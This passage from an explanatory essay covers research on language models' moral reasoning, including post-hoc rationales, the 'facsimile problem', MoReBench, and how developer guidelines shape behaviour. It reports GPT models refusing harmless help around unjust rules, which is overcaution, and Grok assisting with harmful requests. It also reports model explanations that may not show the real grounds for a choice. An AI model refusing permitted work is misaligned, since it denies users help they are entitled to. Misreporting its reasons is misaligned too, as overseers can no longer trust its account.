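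Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models without this training. All six saved the larger group more often than their counterparts, and five used more consequentialist rationales. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt, as in the experiment on simulated bargaining.

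The reasons models generated before choosing predicted their choices better than the reasons they generated afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that the later explanations may be justifications for choices made on other grounds, such as associations learned in training. They add that even the earlier reasoning may not show what produced the answer. Crash investigators therefore can't assume that a system's explanation shows why it acted as it did.

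### Right answers and the right reasons

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini propose a programme for testing this worry in a paper published in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). A model that has read thousands of discussions of Switch could recommend turning the trolley without responding to anything morally relevant in the case. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem". It matters for safety because a model that imitates familiar answers may fail in an emergency that nobody has written about.

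UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the tests that the *Nature* paper recommends. Researchers should invent cases that are unlikely to resemble the training data. They should also change one detail at a time, since a competent model will respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. For example, it matters whether a lie is part of a surprise party, but not whether someone tells it on Monday or Tuesday. Rewording a question should make no difference either, yet researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

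The brake-failure case could easily become a test of this kind. If a model's stated aim is to minimise expected deaths, its answer should change when the risk to each of the five falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but not when the car is blue instead of red. The test measures whether the model applies the theory consistently, but not whether the theory is right. Haas and colleagues think that AI systems used worldwide need a new standard because cultures disagree about morality.

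*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that this research put too much emphasis on matching human verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues made an early attempt to correct this, using only twelve cases. They found that several models did worse than people at picking out the morally relevant facts when a story also contained irrelevant ones.

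Seth Lazar, who worked on both papers, has since become more optimistic. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he reports a later test with 1,000 cases in which distracting material hardly changed which facts the models picked out. However, that result compares each model's answers with and without the distractions, so it measures stability rather than accuracy.

Lazar also disputes the pessimistic reading of another test. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) scored models' moral reasoning against detailed criteria that philosophers had written for each case. The best models scored about 60% to 70%. Lazar objects that nobody knows how well a person would have done, since the philosophers wrote criteria instead of answering the cases. When Lazar's team had models write the criteria, the models scored as high as 89%. This shows that models can identify what a good answer should consider,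 but a model could do that and still leave some of it out when it answers.

Chiu and colleagues also used 150 examples to test reasoning under five moral theories, and found that models favoured some theories over others, including Bentham's act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. They suggest that popular training methods may be the cause. If so, developers may have given a model a leaning towards a moral theory without choosing one.

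### What developers write down

Developers also try to influence moral reasoning through published guidelines. Lazar considers Anthropic's approach closer to open-ended moral reasoning and OpenAI's more legalistic. In one of his team's experiments, users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed, which resembles the rule worship that critics see in rule consequentialism. Grok helped almost indiscriminately, even with many harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart.

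Lazar blames OpenAI's guidelines for the refusals. That may be right, but the models also differ in their data and training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the guidelines.

*Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, raises the concern that words like "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in any such document, and that different groups of people understand them differently. When a company turns these words into principles, scores or ordered lists, it can use them in training, but it also decides which disagreements can still affect the result. Assigning credences to moral theories or ranking norms has the same effect. For example, a pedestrian who objects to a vehicle's policy can ask its developer to raise the credence in contractualism. But if the developer has represented contractualism only by the greatest individual risk, the vehicle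 will not consider a complaint about being chosen by race, however high the credence is.
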